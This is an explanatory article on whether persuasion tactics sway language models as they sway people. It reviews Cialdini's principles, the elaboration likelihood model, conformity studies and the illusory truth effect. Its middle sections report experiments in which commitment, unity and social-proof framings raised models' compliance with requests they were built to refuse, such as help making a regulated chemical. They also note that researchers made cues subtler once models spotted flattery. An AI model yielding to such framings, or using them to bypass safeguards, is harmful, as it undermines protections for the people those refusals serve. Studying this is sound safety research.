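# Whether the same persuasion tactics work on language models and on people

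## The question and the terms it needs

Persuasion is an attempt to change what someone believes, feels or does by talking or writing to them. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, distinguish it from other kinds of influence because it is intentional, does not coerce, and works through symbols, typically language. Social scientists have studied persuasion in people for nearly a century. In the last few years, researchers have also begun testing it on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some want to know how easily a model can be persuaded. Others want to use models as a cheap substitute for human participants, and how well that works depends on whether the same things sway both.

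A group of estate agents had its reception staff mention a colleague's credentials before putting a caller through, for example that the head of sales had been selling property for over 20 years. Appointments rose by 20% and signed contracts by 15%, according to *The Science of Persuasion*, a page from Influence at Work, a company that teaches the psychologist Robert Cialdini's methods. The same introduction could be put in a prompt that tells a language model to act as a home owner who is thinking of selling and asks whether it will book an appointment. If the model says yes, the introduction may still not have worked the way it did on people. The model might have said yes without it or with any other introduction, or it might say no if the 20 years were changed to 15. The outcomes also differ, because the estate agents counted signed contracts, while the model has no house to sell and only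 produces text.

The persuader is the person or model that tries to change a view or obtain compliance, and the persuadee is the person or model it targets. A tactic is a recognisable way of persuading, such as citing an authority or telling a moving story. A simulated user is a language model prompted to act as a person, which researchers and developers use in place of human participants or human feedback. The imaginary home owner is one example. In *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Breum, Egdal and colleagues (2023) made another with a two-sentence prompt telling the model that it was a climate change skeptic and that a believer would try to convince it.

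Substituting simulated users for people matters most in training. A developer can have a model write many replies, score each one by how much it persuades a simulated user, and adjust the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. This changes the model's policy, the rule that determines its replies. Because the procedure uses no human reactions, the policy shifts toward whatever persuades the simulated user. If simulated users are swayed by famous names but people want evidence, the model will learn to cite famous names. In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) note that work with simulated users assumes these models reproduce human psychology, including the ways people resist persuasion.

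### Level, order and single cases

"The same" can mean at least three things here, and a model can match people in one sense but not another. The numbers in the table below are made-up persuasion rates, where a persuasion rate is the share of attempts after which the researcher counts the persuadee as persuaded.

| Message | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's name, draft 1 | 50% | 90% | 10% | 30% |
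| Expert's name, draft 2 | 30% | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Evidence, draft 1 | 40% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Evidence, draft 2 | 20% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Moving story, draft 1 | 30% | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| Moving story, draft 2 | 10% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Average | 30% | 70% | 30% | 30% |

Agreement in level means that messages persuade models as much as they persuade people. Models B and C show this agreement, at least on average. Model A is far easier to persuade than people are.

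Agreement in order means that the tactics rank the same for a model as for people. For people, the expert's name averages 40%, evidence 30% and the story 20%. Model A gives 80%, 70% and 60%, which is the same ranking. Model B gives 20%, 30% and 40%, which reverses the ranking, but a researcher who compared only overall averages would miss this because both are 30%.

Case-by-case agreement means that the same individual messages succeed with models and with people. Model C matches people's overall average and their average for each tactic, but it always favors the draft that persuades people less. Its correlation with people across the six messages is −0.2, slightly worse than no relation, while Model A's is 1.

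The kind of agreement that matters depends on the use. Forecasting how many people a campaign will win over requires the right level. Choosing between a story and a statistic requires only the right order, even if the level is wrong. Choosing between two drafts requires case-by-case agreement, so Model A would be excellent for that purpose despite being useless for forecasting. Training also requires case-by-case agreement, because it compares individual replies.

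An experiment can rank tactics only if their success rates have room to differ. Models tend to agree with whoever is addressing them, which researchers call sycophancy, and a sufficiently sycophantic persuadee would give every tactic a success rate near 100%. A model that refuses everything would give every tactic a rate of zero, which is equally useless for ranking them. The reliability of a ranking also depends on sample size. Breum and colleagues ran 100 dialogues for each combination of tactic and stubbornness of the persuadee. With 100 attempts, a measured rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, and two tactics with rates near 40% must differ by about 14 points before their order is reasonably secure.

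### The lists of tactics

Comparing tactics requires a list of them, and the studies draw on several that nobody designed to fit together.

The oldest classification is Aristotle's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* explains that a speech can persuade through the character of the speaker (ethos), the emotional state of the listener (pathos) or the argument itself (logos). Logos includes arguments that only seem to prove their point, so an appeal to logos need not be good reasoning. All three means come from the speech itself. Aristotle puts witnesses, contracts and oaths in a separate class because they already exist and the speaker only uses them. A cited outside expert seems closer to one of these witnesses than to the speaker's own character, but modern usage puts both under ethos, as the credibility of the speaker or of the source.

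Cialdini got his list by watching professionals. He spent a long period as a participant observer of the techniques that marketers, fund raisers and salespeople learn and use, and he came away with six principles behind them. Unity joined the list later and made seven:

- Authority: people follow credible, knowledgeable experts.
- Commitment: people try to stay consistent with what they have said or done. Home owners who had put a small road-safety card in their window ten days earlier were four times as willing to accept an ugly billboard on the lawn.
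- Liking: people say yes to those they like, and they like people who resemble them, compliment them or cooperate with them.
- Reciprocity: people return favours. One mint with the restaurant bill raised tips by about 3%, two mints by 14%.
- Scarcity: people want more of what they can have less of.
- Social proof: people look at what others like them are doing. Marking a dessert as the most popular one can raise its sales by as much as 18%.
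- Unity: people say yes to members of their own group. Manchester United fans were likelier to help an injured runner if his shirt was their team's colour.

The examples come from Influence at Work and from London Business School's *Influence*, an article by Cialdini and the consultant Steve Martin. Both were written for managers and give few details of the experiments, so the percentages are better read as illustrations than as estimates.

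The seven principles leave out argument. Cialdini and Martin present them as what gets people to say yes, apart from evidence and economic self-interest. An experiment that tests only these principles can therefore show that citing an expert persuades better than citing no one, but not whether it persuades better than a good reason. The principles also have to be adapted for language models. A diner can eat a mint, and a billboard on the lawn is a real nuisance, but for a model both have to be described in text. A test of "reciprocity" on a model is therefore usually a test of a described favour.

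A third list comes from research on relationships rather than persuasion. Deri and colleagues reviewed decades of sociology and social psychology and identified ten dimensions along which people describe their ties to others: knowledge, power, status, trust, support, romance, similarity, identity, fun and conflict. In *Ten Social Dimensions of Conversations and Relationships*, Choi, Aiello and colleagues (2020) paid crowdworkers to mark these dimensions in about 9,000 short texts and trained classifiers to detect them. Breum and colleagues then dropped romance and turned the other nine into instructions for a language model acting as the persuader. For support, they told the model to be friendly and caring, show sympathy and offer encouragement.

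Zeng and colleagues (2024) divide the field much more finely, into 40 techniques. A technique's inclusion in their classification is not evidence that it works on people or on models.

The next table lines up the three shorter lists. The matches are approximate, and some are arguable. Aristotle gives a chapter to each specific emotion named in the second column.

| What the persuader does | Aristotle | Cialdini | Social dimensions |
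|---|---|---|---|
| Gives facts or reasons | logos | none | knowledge |
| Names an expert who agrees | ethos in modern usage, closer to a witness in Aristotle | authority | knowledge, perhaps trust |
| Invokes rank or a uniform | ethos | authority | power |
| Tells a moving story | pathos (pity, fear) | none | support, at most |
| Praises the persuadee | pathos (friendly affection) | liking | status |
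| Points to a shared taste or outlook | pathos (friendly affection) | liking | similarity |
| Points to a shared group | pathos (friendly affection) | unity | identity |
| Does a favour first | pathos (gratefulness) | reciprocity | support |
| Reports that many others agree | none | social proof | trust, on a loose reading |
| Recalls an earlier promise | none | commitment | none |
| Warns that the offer will run out | pathos (fear) | scarcity | none |

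Repetition, perhaps the simplest tactic there is, has no row, because none of the three lists has a place for it.

Some of the labels are misleading, "authority" most of all. Influence at Work uses it to explain both why patients do their exercises more reliably when their physiotherapist's diplomas hang on the wall and why people more readily give a stranger change for a parking meter if the stranger is in uniform. The diplomas signal knowledge, while the uniform mostly signals position. Choi and colleagues list "expertise" as a keyword for their knowledge dimension and "authority" as a keyword for power. So one study may find that authority works and another that power does not, without contradicting each other.

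"Status" means conferring appreciation or admiration on the other person, although it sounds like the persuader's own standing. It is close to flattery and belongs with Cialdini's liking. "Trust" has two senses. Breum and colleagues define it as expressing reliance on the actions or opinions of others, but the keywords in Choi and colleagues' table include "trustworthy" and "honest", which describe someone others can rely on, a sense close to ethos.

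Real messages also mix tactics. Choi and colleagues showed their crowdworkers a sentence in which one introvert offers another sympathy before a party, which expresses both support and similarity. *Multidimensional Tie Strength and Economic Development* (2022) notes that any sentence may convey several dimensions at once. If a message written to be supportive persuades better than one written to be factual, the cause may be something else that came with the support. Breum and colleagues ran a classifier over their arguments to check whether each carried its intended dimension. The arguments did so for every dimension except power, where the classifier could not tell them apart from arguments written with no tactic in the prompt.

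### Weighing arguments and relying on cues

Psychologists have a theory of when each kind of tactic works on people, and it is known as the elaboration likelihood model ("model" here means a theory, not a language model). Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed it in the 1980s to explain conflicting findings. Expert sources and sound arguments usually made messages more persuasive, but, according to the science-education publisher JoVE, some studies found that messages could persuade people without them.

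Elaboration is thinking about the message. *Central and Peripheral Routes*, which applies the theory to consumers, describes attitude change on the central route as the result of diligently considering the information a person feels is central. Whether the person is persuaded then depends on the quality of the arguments. On the peripheral route, the person thinks little about the message and relies on cues. The cues listed in Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* include the speaker's looks or apparent expertise, the number of arguments regardless of their quality, catchy music and the reader's mood. Attitudes formed on the central route tend to last longer, resist counter-persuasion better and predict behaviour more reliably.

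The route a person takes depends on motivation and ability, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *8.1 Elaboration Likelihood Model*. The theory's first principle, as Petty (2020) states it in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model*, is that the likelihood of thinking varies with the situation. So the same expert's name can matter a great deal to someone half listening and hardly at all to someone who works through the argument. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) observe that, like Petty and Cacioppo's model, the other leading framework of the time, Chaiken and Eagly's heuristic systematic model, has two qualitatively different modes of persuasion.

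Predicting an outcome from the theory requires knowing how motivated and able the persuadee is to think about the message. Experimenters can control both in people, for instance by making the topic matter to them personally or by distracting them while they read. It is unclear what would count as either in a language model. A model processes every word of the prompt, whatever the subject, which could mean that it is always on the central route and that argument quality should matter most. But it also learned its responses from human writing, in which people often defer to doctors and follow crowds, so it could just as well rely on cues. If a model is simulating a user, its prompt may describe a careful or a careless reader, and a good imitation would behave accordingly. The theory is compatible with all of these possibilities, so it doesn't readily predict which will occur.

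Researchers can borrow the design of persuasion experiments on people. They write strong and weak arguments for the same claim, attribute each to an expert and to someone with no expertise, and see which difference changes the persuadee's answer. With a model as the persuadee, this would show whether arguments or sources affect its replies more, but not why. Breum and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms that lead a model to signal a change of opinion are unknown, and that if models lack a human-like grasp of what arguments mean, the link between an argument's quality and the change of opinion becomes doubtful. They also raise the possibility that an argument's length accounts for part of its effect.

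### What counts as persuaded

The caller who hears about the head of sales and his 20 years may come to believe he is the best agent in town. She may not believe it but book an appointment anyway because refusing feels awkward. Or she may think the introduction is very good and still hang up. Persuasion researchers measure all three outcomes and tend to use the same word for them.

Researchers measure belief change by asking for a person's view before and after a message, or by comparing people who saw the message with people who did not. Noels and colleagues distinguish beliefs (what someone accepts as true) from attitudes (how someone feels about a policy, person or issue), and for some topics the two differ substantially. They describe an experiment by Karakaş and Jaeger in which a conversation with a model weakened people's belief that eating meat is necessary or natural, but did not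 change their view that it is nice or normal.

The second outcome is agreement to a request, which is what Cialdini's principles are about. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) apply those principles to models and count how often a model goes along with a request that its developers designed it to refuse. The third outcome is a rating, where the researcher asks how convincing a message is or which of two messages is more convincing. Noels and colleagues class ratings as proxies, because readers can find a message persuasive in principle and keep their own opinion.

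In people, these outcomes diverge often enough to matter. When Böhm and colleagues told readers that an AI had written some advice, the readers judged the source less competent but were no less willing to follow the advice. Matz and colleagues tailored messages to people's personalities and found smaller and less consistent effects on what people would pay or donate than on how persuasive they thought the messages were. (Both results are in the survey by Noels and colleagues.) The divergence fits Petty's account of behaviour, in which attitudes are only one influence, alongside norms, habits and skills. People can also comply more without judging better. Marusich and colleagues gave 320 people predictions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. People who also saw a written explanation followed the predictions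 more often, right or wrong, but their accuracy did not improve.

Measures of persuasion mean something slightly different when the persuadee is a model. Some experiments on people follow up with participants after weeks or months to see whether a new belief has lasted. The model that Breum and colleagues used stores nothing between conversations, and within a conversation it has access to earlier messages only because the software includes them with each new prompt. A change of mind in such a model is therefore a different answer later in the same text. When a model rates a message, it can give a first-person judgement of whether the message convinced it or a third-person prediction of how somebody else would react. The two may not agree, so a study needs to measure them separately.

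Comparisons between models and people therefore need to use the same measure for both, and some do not. Breum and colleagues asked their model skeptic, yes or no, whether it was now convinced that climate change is real and human-made. They asked people which of two arguments was more convincing, and showed them only arguments that had already convinced the model. Where the two rankings of tactics differ, the cause may be a difference between models and people or just the different questions.

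## Experiments that use the principles of human influence on models

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment to test all seven of Cialdini's principles on language models. Cialdini is a co-author. The experiment measured how often a model complied with requests its developers want it to refuse, all of which asked for help making a regulated chemical. It did not measure belief.

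The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three are among their companies' smaller models, and all are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. For each principle, the researchers wrote a prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and setting that did not. After a trial run, they chose six chemicals that models neither always refused nor always helped with, so that the rate of compliance could rise or fall. Three models, six chemicals, seven principles and two versions of the prompt make 252 combinations. The researchers ran 500 conversations for each, or 126,000 in all.

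Newer models often give partial answers, so the scale had three levels: no help, partial help that left out key details, and full help. Another language model graded the conversations. Two human raters also graded a sample (70 conversations, according to Dolan's *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, 2026), and the scores correlated at about 0.73. Some grades must therefore be wrong, but the errors would create a difference between treatment and control only if they fell unevenly between the two.

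Compliance, counting both partial and full help, was 35.3% with the control prompts and 51.3% with the persuasive ones. The first two columns of figures below come from the paper, and the other three are calculated from them.

| Principle | Control | Treatment | Rise in points | Treatment ÷ control | Share of refusals that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 | 1.4 | 13% |
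| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 | 1.8 | 68% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 | 1.4 | 9% |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 | 1.3 | 9% |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 | 1.2 | 20% |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 | 1.3 | 44% |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 | 2.0 | 29% |

Each percentage is based on 9,000 conversations, so chance could shift it by only about a point either way. The rise appeared in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle and was statistically significant in 19. Commitment accounts for a third of the total rise, and without it the average would be 12 points instead of 16.

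The experiment followed a pilot that the same group published in 2025. Across 28,000 conversations, GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model without a reasoning step, complied in 33% of control conversations and 72% of persuasive ones. Half of the conversations asked the model to insult the user, and half asked about a restricted chemical. When Meincke and colleagues tested a wider set of insults and chemicals, the increase in compliance fell from 39 percentage points to 28. With the larger GPT-4o, the principles made a difference in only about half of cases. In the rest, the model already complied nearly always or nearly never.

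The rise fell from about 40 points in the pilot to 16 in the main experiment. Meincke and colleagues attribute the difference to the weaker model and to the insult, which is an easier request. The pilot's figures give the second reason little support, because the rise was 39 points for the insult and 38 for the chemical. A likelier contributor is that newer models sometimes detect the tactic. Their written reasoning occasionally included remarks that the user was flattering them, and two of the researchers told Dolan that compliance drops sharply when this happens. In response, the researchers made some of the cues less conspicuous.

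That revision matters when interpreting the 21 rises out of 21. If the researchers replaced wordings that models recognized as persuasion attempts, they kept prompts that had some chance of working, and a set written by someone else might do worse. Other research on models is similarly selective. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (2026) tests 13 strategies, including authority and social proof, but leaves out threats because they often trigger refusals.

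### Why the seven results are not a ranking

Meincke and colleagues warn against using the table to rank the principles from commitment at the top to liking at the bottom. One reason is that the order depends on the measure. Social proof comes third by points, fifth by ratio and second by the share of refusals that disappeared, while unity comes first by ratio and third by share of refusals. None of these measures is the correct one, and the choice between them would matter less if all seven principles had started from the same baseline.

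The baselines range from 19% to 57%, although the chemicals were the same. The control prompts caused that spread, since each has its own setting to match its persuasive version, and some settings evidently make a model more willing to help even without a persuasion principle. The pilot had the same problem, but worse. In its questions about a chemical, control compliance was 0.7% in the commitment pair and 99.9% in the liking pair. Liking appeared to fail there, with 99.6% compliance in the treatment condition, because compliance could hardly go any higher. On the insult request, liking raised compliance from 28% to 50%.

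A second reason is the small number of wordings. The 18,000 conversations behind each principle all use versions of one pair of prompts. This gives a very precise estimate of that pair's effect, but another way of expressing authority could work much better or much worse, and repeating the same pair would not reveal the difference. For a claim about authority in general, the sample size is the number of different authority prompts, which here is close to one. Results also vary widely within a single principle. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that for one chemical the unity cue raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%, compared with an average increase from 23% to 45% across all models and chemicals.

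Commitment was the most reliable principle in the pilot's wider set of requests, while the order of the other six changed from one request to the next. Commitment's lead is harder to interpret, though, because its persuasive and control versions are the least well matched of the seven pairs. The persuasive version includes an earlier exchange in which the model has already answered an easier request, and the control has no earlier exchange. The other pairs differ by only a few words.

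### The same techniques on people

Meincke and colleagues describe models as responding to persuasion the way humans do, but their experiment had no human participants. They base the comparison on the finding that compliance rose with each principle, as Cialdini's work would predict for people. The effects therefore match in direction, which is weaker evidence of similarity than a match in compliance rates, in the ranking of the principles by effect, or in individual cases. For two of the principles, studies of people allow a rough comparison of effect sizes.

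The human counterpart of the commitment prompt is the foot-in-the-door technique, a small request followed by a larger one. *Techniques of Social Influence* (Dolinski, 2016) describes the 1966 experiments by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser that started this research. They telephoned housewives and asked whether a group of men could come and list all the household products in their home. Of those who heard only this request, 22% agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap some days earlier.

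*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* notes that nobody has since obtained an effect that large. In its own direct replication, the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and in neither country in 2013. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, pooled the experiments in which both requests were for something helpful, such as a donation or volunteering, and estimated the effect at 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.59).

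The usual conversion from standard deviations to percentages implies that an effect of 0.44 would raise people's compliance from 47% to about 66%, or to 60% and 72% at the ends of the interval. Compliance in the three models rose from 47% to 83%, nearly twice the increase estimated for people.

But even the shared direction is less informative than it seems, because the requests differ. People in those studies did one good deed and then another, whereas the models answered a permissible request and then one they should have refused. Ferguson and colleagues also pooled experiments on bad behaviour. After a good deed, people were slightly more likely to do something bad (0.25 standard deviations), which researchers explain as a sense of having earned it. After a bad deed, people showed no reliable tendency to do another. A model's answer to a permissible chemistry question is neither a good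 deed nor a bad one, so it isn't obvious which of these human results it should resemble.

The closest human figures for reciprocity come from studies of the door-in-the-face technique, in which the persuader asks for far too much, accepts the refusal and then asks for less. The other person is supposed to repay this concession by agreeing. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* finds a correlation of 0.14 between using the technique and people saying yes, across 89 comparisons, and 0.08 between using it and people doing what they were asked, across 53. The effect is small but seems to have lasted. *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time?*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports a successful replication of the 1975 study by Cialdini and others that introduced the technique. The models' rise from 24% to 31% also corresponds to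 a correlation of 0.08. The match is partly coincidence, because the models' prompts described a favour rather than a concession. Still, of the two principles with pooled human figures, commitment has a much larger effect than reciprocity on both models and people.

The famous human experiments on authority and social proof resemble the prompts less closely. Meincke and colleagues cite an experiment in which nurses followed improper medical orders from a caller who claimed to be a physician. Dolinski recalls Stanley Milgram's experiment, in which most participants kept giving what they believed were electric shocks, up to 450 volts. In both, someone in charge gave an order, so the authority came from rank, whereas a prompt that mentions a celebrated expert appeals mostly to knowledge. Solomon Asch's classic experiment on social proof put participants in a group whose other members all gave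 the same wrong answer about the length of a line. Experiments on models can resemble Asch's more closely, because they can also use questions with right answers.

### What experts, friends and other models add

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models (Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1) 900 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 300 were about a short passage, 300 required several steps of reasoning and 300 were moral judgements. After each question, the models read a sentence stating that one, three, five or nine others had given a particular answer. The others were described as friends of the user, experts in the field or other language models. Their answer was right half the time, at random, and came without reasons. Only the label and the number changed, so the design avoids most of the problems caused by differences in wording.

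The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine others had given it. The last column shows how often they were wrong when the prompt included no one else's answer, from the best to the worst model.

| Questions | Nine experts wrong | Nine other models wrong | No other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a passage | 37% | 16% | 10–12% |
| Several steps of reasoning | 39% | 16% | 4–11% |
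| Moral judgement | 64% | 39% | 13–38% |

The last column matters because a model that agrees with a wrong answer may have made the same mistake on its own. On the reading questions, nine unanimous language models added about five percentage points to the error rate, and nine experts added about 25. Nine friends had no more influence than nine language models. Larger groups had more influence, but the label on the group mattered more than its size. Bajaj and Tiganj note that people in experiments also conform more to larger groups, that unanimity increases conformity, and that conformity often levels off.

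In a second experiment, models were given opposite answers to the same question, one from a person and one from a language model. They changed their original answer in only about 4% to 13% of cases. When they did change, they adopted the person's answer 81% to 95% of the time if the person was an expert, but only 28% to 40% of the time if the person was a friend, so a friend's answer influenced them less than the language model's.

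Counting changed answers can miss shifts in probability that don't change the answer. For Llama on the reading questions, the researchers could read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly. Nine mistaken experts shifted the log-odds towards their answer by 7.97 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2,900. Nine mistaken language models multiplied the odds by about 40, and nine mistaken friends by about 10. If the answer stayed correct after a shift as large as the experts caused, the model must have initially given it a probability very close to 1.

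This experiment also had no human participants, and there is reason to expect people to behave differently in it. Psychologists distinguish informational influence, where people treat others' answers as evidence, from normative influence, where they go along to avoid standing out. Asch's participants faced both. Bajaj and Tiganj point out that a model answering a single prompt has no group to face afterwards. This may be why friends moved the models so little. A stranger's friends are poor evidence about banking history, but a person in a room with them would also feel social pressure to agree.

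Compliance also seems to depend on who is in the crowd, but the results conflict. Two of the researchers behind the PNAS paper told Dolan that a survey of people made a model more likely to do something, while a survey of AIs had no effect. In their pilot, however, the social-proof prompt for the insult cited the behaviour of other language models, and compliance rose from 90% to 96%. For Bajaj and Tiganj's four models, ordinary people had no more influence than machines. The tasks and models differed, which may be enough to explain the conflict. It is still unclear who counts as the "similar others" of Cialdini's principle for a language model.

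### Human patterns, or something simpler

Meincke and colleagues call models "parahuman", meaning that they act as if they had human motives despite having no human experience. They offer a two-stage explanation, which they consider the most plausible but not established. First, models learn from a vast amount of human writing in which people defer to experts, return favours and continue what they have started, so words that signal such a situation make the usual human response more probable. Developers then adjust the models using feedback from people who prefer polite and cooperative replies, which strengthens the tendency to comply.

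Bajaj and Tiganj's results fit this account. Reading questions don't prompt refusals, so the expert label cannot have worked by weakening one. It also cannot have worked by getting the model to repeat an earlier answer, because there was none. The model must have learned some form of deference to experts in training. Experts are right more often than other people, so a system that learned only statistical patterns from the same text would defer to them without any social motive.

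Two explanations simpler than the parahuman one could also explain the compliance results. The first concerns commitment. A language model continues the text before it, and after the assistant has given one helpful answer, the most natural continuation is another. This would happen whether or not the model had learned anything about keeping promises. The design of the experiments on people rules out a comparable explanation. In Freedman and Fraser's second study, a different person made the larger request two weeks later, and compliance still rose, from 17% to 76% when the two requests were most alike. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, varied both the delay and the requester and found that the technique raised compliance in every combination except one. The effect in people therefore outlasts the conversation, which no one has shown for models.

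The other rival explanation is that the cue changes what the request seems to be for. Suppose a stranger asks a doorman for the code to a building. If half of all strangers who ask are residents, and residents mention a neighbour by name three times as often as intruders do, then a stranger who names a neighbour is three times as likely to be a resident as an intruder. The doorman may give him the code without liking him any better. Likewise, a sentence about who is asking, or how common the question is, can make a harmless purpose more probable. The smallest rises in the PNAS experiment, 7 to 9 points, came from liking, reciprocity and scarcity, which rely on cues such as praise, a favour or a deadline that give little evidence of why someone wants an answer. Authority, social proof and unity give more evidence of purpose, and they produced rises of 10, 19 and 22 points. We would expect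 this pattern if the purpose explanation were right, although the warning against ranking the principles applies to this comparison as well.

An experiment could separate these explanations by using a harmless request that an arbitrary rule forbids. For example, a furniture shop's assistant might have instructions not to write poetry, and the user asks for a poem. The researcher then varies what happened before the request.

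| Before the large request | Commitment predicts | Repetition predicts | Purpose predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model grants a small, related request | rise | rise | rise |
| A different assistant grants it in the same transcript | no rise | rise | rise |
| The user makes the small request and the transcript shows no answer | no rise | no rise | rise |
| The model attempts an unrelated request and fails | rise | no rise | no rise |

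The PNAS experiment tested only the first row, where all three agree. Freedman and Fraser's 1966 study had two comparison groups of this kind: one had only heard about the consumer organisation, and the other had agreed to an interview that did not take place. Compliance in these groups was 28% and 33%, not reliably higher than the 22% among women who had received no earlier call. The last row copies one of Dolinski's own experiments. A man asked passers-by for directions to a street that did not exist, and nearly all of them tried and failed to help. A hundred metres on, a woman asked them to watch her heavy bag, and 58% agreed, compared with 34% of people who had not been asked for directions. Repetition would not easily explain the same behaviour in a model.

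For the principles other than commitment, the useful control is to state the user's purpose in both versions of the prompt and choose a purpose the model has no reason to doubt. If naming an expert still raises compliance by 10 points, the name affects the model in some way other than by giving it information about the user.

It would also help to test the two stages of Meincke and colleagues' explanation separately. The first stage is training on text, and the second is training on human feedback. A model trained only on text rarely refuses anything, so compliance is no use as a measure at that stage, but Bajaj and Tiganj's questions would work. If the expert label moves the model as much before the feedback as after, the text is responsible. Meincke and colleagues also conclude that susceptibility lies deeper than explicit reasoning, because reasoning models gave way too. But every conversation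 had reasoning switched on. Finding out what reasoning contributes would require running the same models with it switched off. Reasoning about the user's likely purpose might well lead a model to help.

Even a model that passed all of these tests would not necessarily share a mechanism with people, because psychologists disagree about the human one. The best-known theory of foot-in-the-door is self-perception, which holds that people who have agreed once conclude that they are the sort of person who helps. Dolinski describes an experiment that supports it. Of the people who had given a short interview without pay, 64% agreed to a longer one, compared with 45% of those who had not given a short interview and 33% of those who had been paid for it, perhaps because the paid group attributed their helpfulness to the money. However, Donald Gorassini and James Olson found that the people who came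 to see themselves as more altruistic were not the ones who then agreed to more. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis, judged the theory seriously flawed, and Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, argues that half a dozen processes act together.

Dolinski asked his students whether they would sign a stranger's petition if the stranger touched them lightly on the arm. They were sure the touch would make them refuse, but field experiments find that it makes people more likely to agree. Milgram's result also surprises people, because hardly anyone can imagine giving the shocks. The text that models are trained on contains a great deal about what people believe about influence, and comparatively little about what they do when they are unaware of it. Asking a simulated user about the touch on the arm would be an easy way to test whether it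 responds like the people in the field experiments or like Dolinski's students.

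## Experiments on repeated claims

People rate a claim as truer if they have seen it before, even if they don't remember seeing it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. It is a useful test of simulated users because the persuader only repeats the claim, without adding a reason, expert or story for them to weigh.

Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino first showed the illusory truth effect in 1977. In three sessions, two weeks apart, students rated how true 60 statements were. The examples in Hassan and Barber's *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (2021) include a true statement, that lithium is the lightest of all metals, and a false one, that the capybara is the largest of the marsupials. Students saw some of the statements again in later sessions and rated them as truer each time, whether the statements were true or false.

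A meta-analysis of 51 studies published up to 2006 found that repeating a claim raised its perceived truth by an average of 0.39 or 0.50 standard deviations, depending on the method. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies with weak results were under-represented in the literature, and correcting for this gave an estimate of 0.37. With an effect of that size, if ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated claim would be rated truer than about 64% of new ones.

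The usual explanation for why people believe repeated claims more is fluency, or ease of processing. A claim takes less effort to read the second time, and people take the ease as a sign of truth. That is often reasonable, since ease and truth tend to go together in everyday life, but ease that comes from repetition is not evidence for the claim. People also rate statements as truer when they are in a legible font or in speech that is easy to understand. In a rival theory, repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a claim mentions, which makes the claim seem more coherent. Both theories depend on the reader's memory.

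### People and GPT-3 in the same experiment

Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues gave people and a language model the same rating task in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023). The model, text-davinci-003, was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and among the best available in early 2023. It is now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but later work has reused the design.

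The researchers wrote 100 statements, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches". In the first phase, 1,000 people in the UK each rated 32 statements, scoring each statement on one of four six-point scales: truth, interest, importance or sentiment (from very sad to very cheerful). In the second phase, they rated 16 statements from the first phase and 16 new ones. A statement that was familiar to some participants was new to others, so the researchers could compare its ratings in the two groups.

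The 1,000 simulated participants worked through the same kind of lists. Their second prompt included each statement from the first phase and the rating the model had given it.

Using four scales separates two ways in which ratings could rise. Familiarity might make people rate a statement higher on everything, as in the mere exposure effect, a liking for whatever is familiar. Or it might change only how true the statement seems. Griffin and colleagues described the change on each scale with a straight line:

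r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

Here r is a statement's average rating when new, r′ is its average rating when familiar, and 3.5 is the middle of the scale. The offset is the rise in rating for a statement that starts at 3.5. A negative tilt means that low ratings rise more than high ones.

Rating a statement on another scale first raised its later truth rating, with an offset of 0.26 in people (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.39) and 0.54 in the model (0.22 to 0.95). The tilt was −0.15 in people and −0.18 in the model. Neither people nor the model showed a reliable offset on the other three scales, so the effect of repetition was specific to truth ratings in both.

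The match was weaker for individual statements. The rise in truth ratings was similar across statements for people but varied widely for the model. The model's ratings of particular claims also differed from people's. For example, its average truth rating for "Spiders have exactly six legs" was 6.0, while people's was 2.0.

The results also looked alike when people and the model rated a statement's truth in both phases. Neither gave a higher rating the second time, but perhaps for different reasons. Ye and colleagues suggest that people who judge truth at the first encounter use what they know and rely less on how easily they process the statement. The model could have copied its earlier rating from the recap.

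### Populist framing of news

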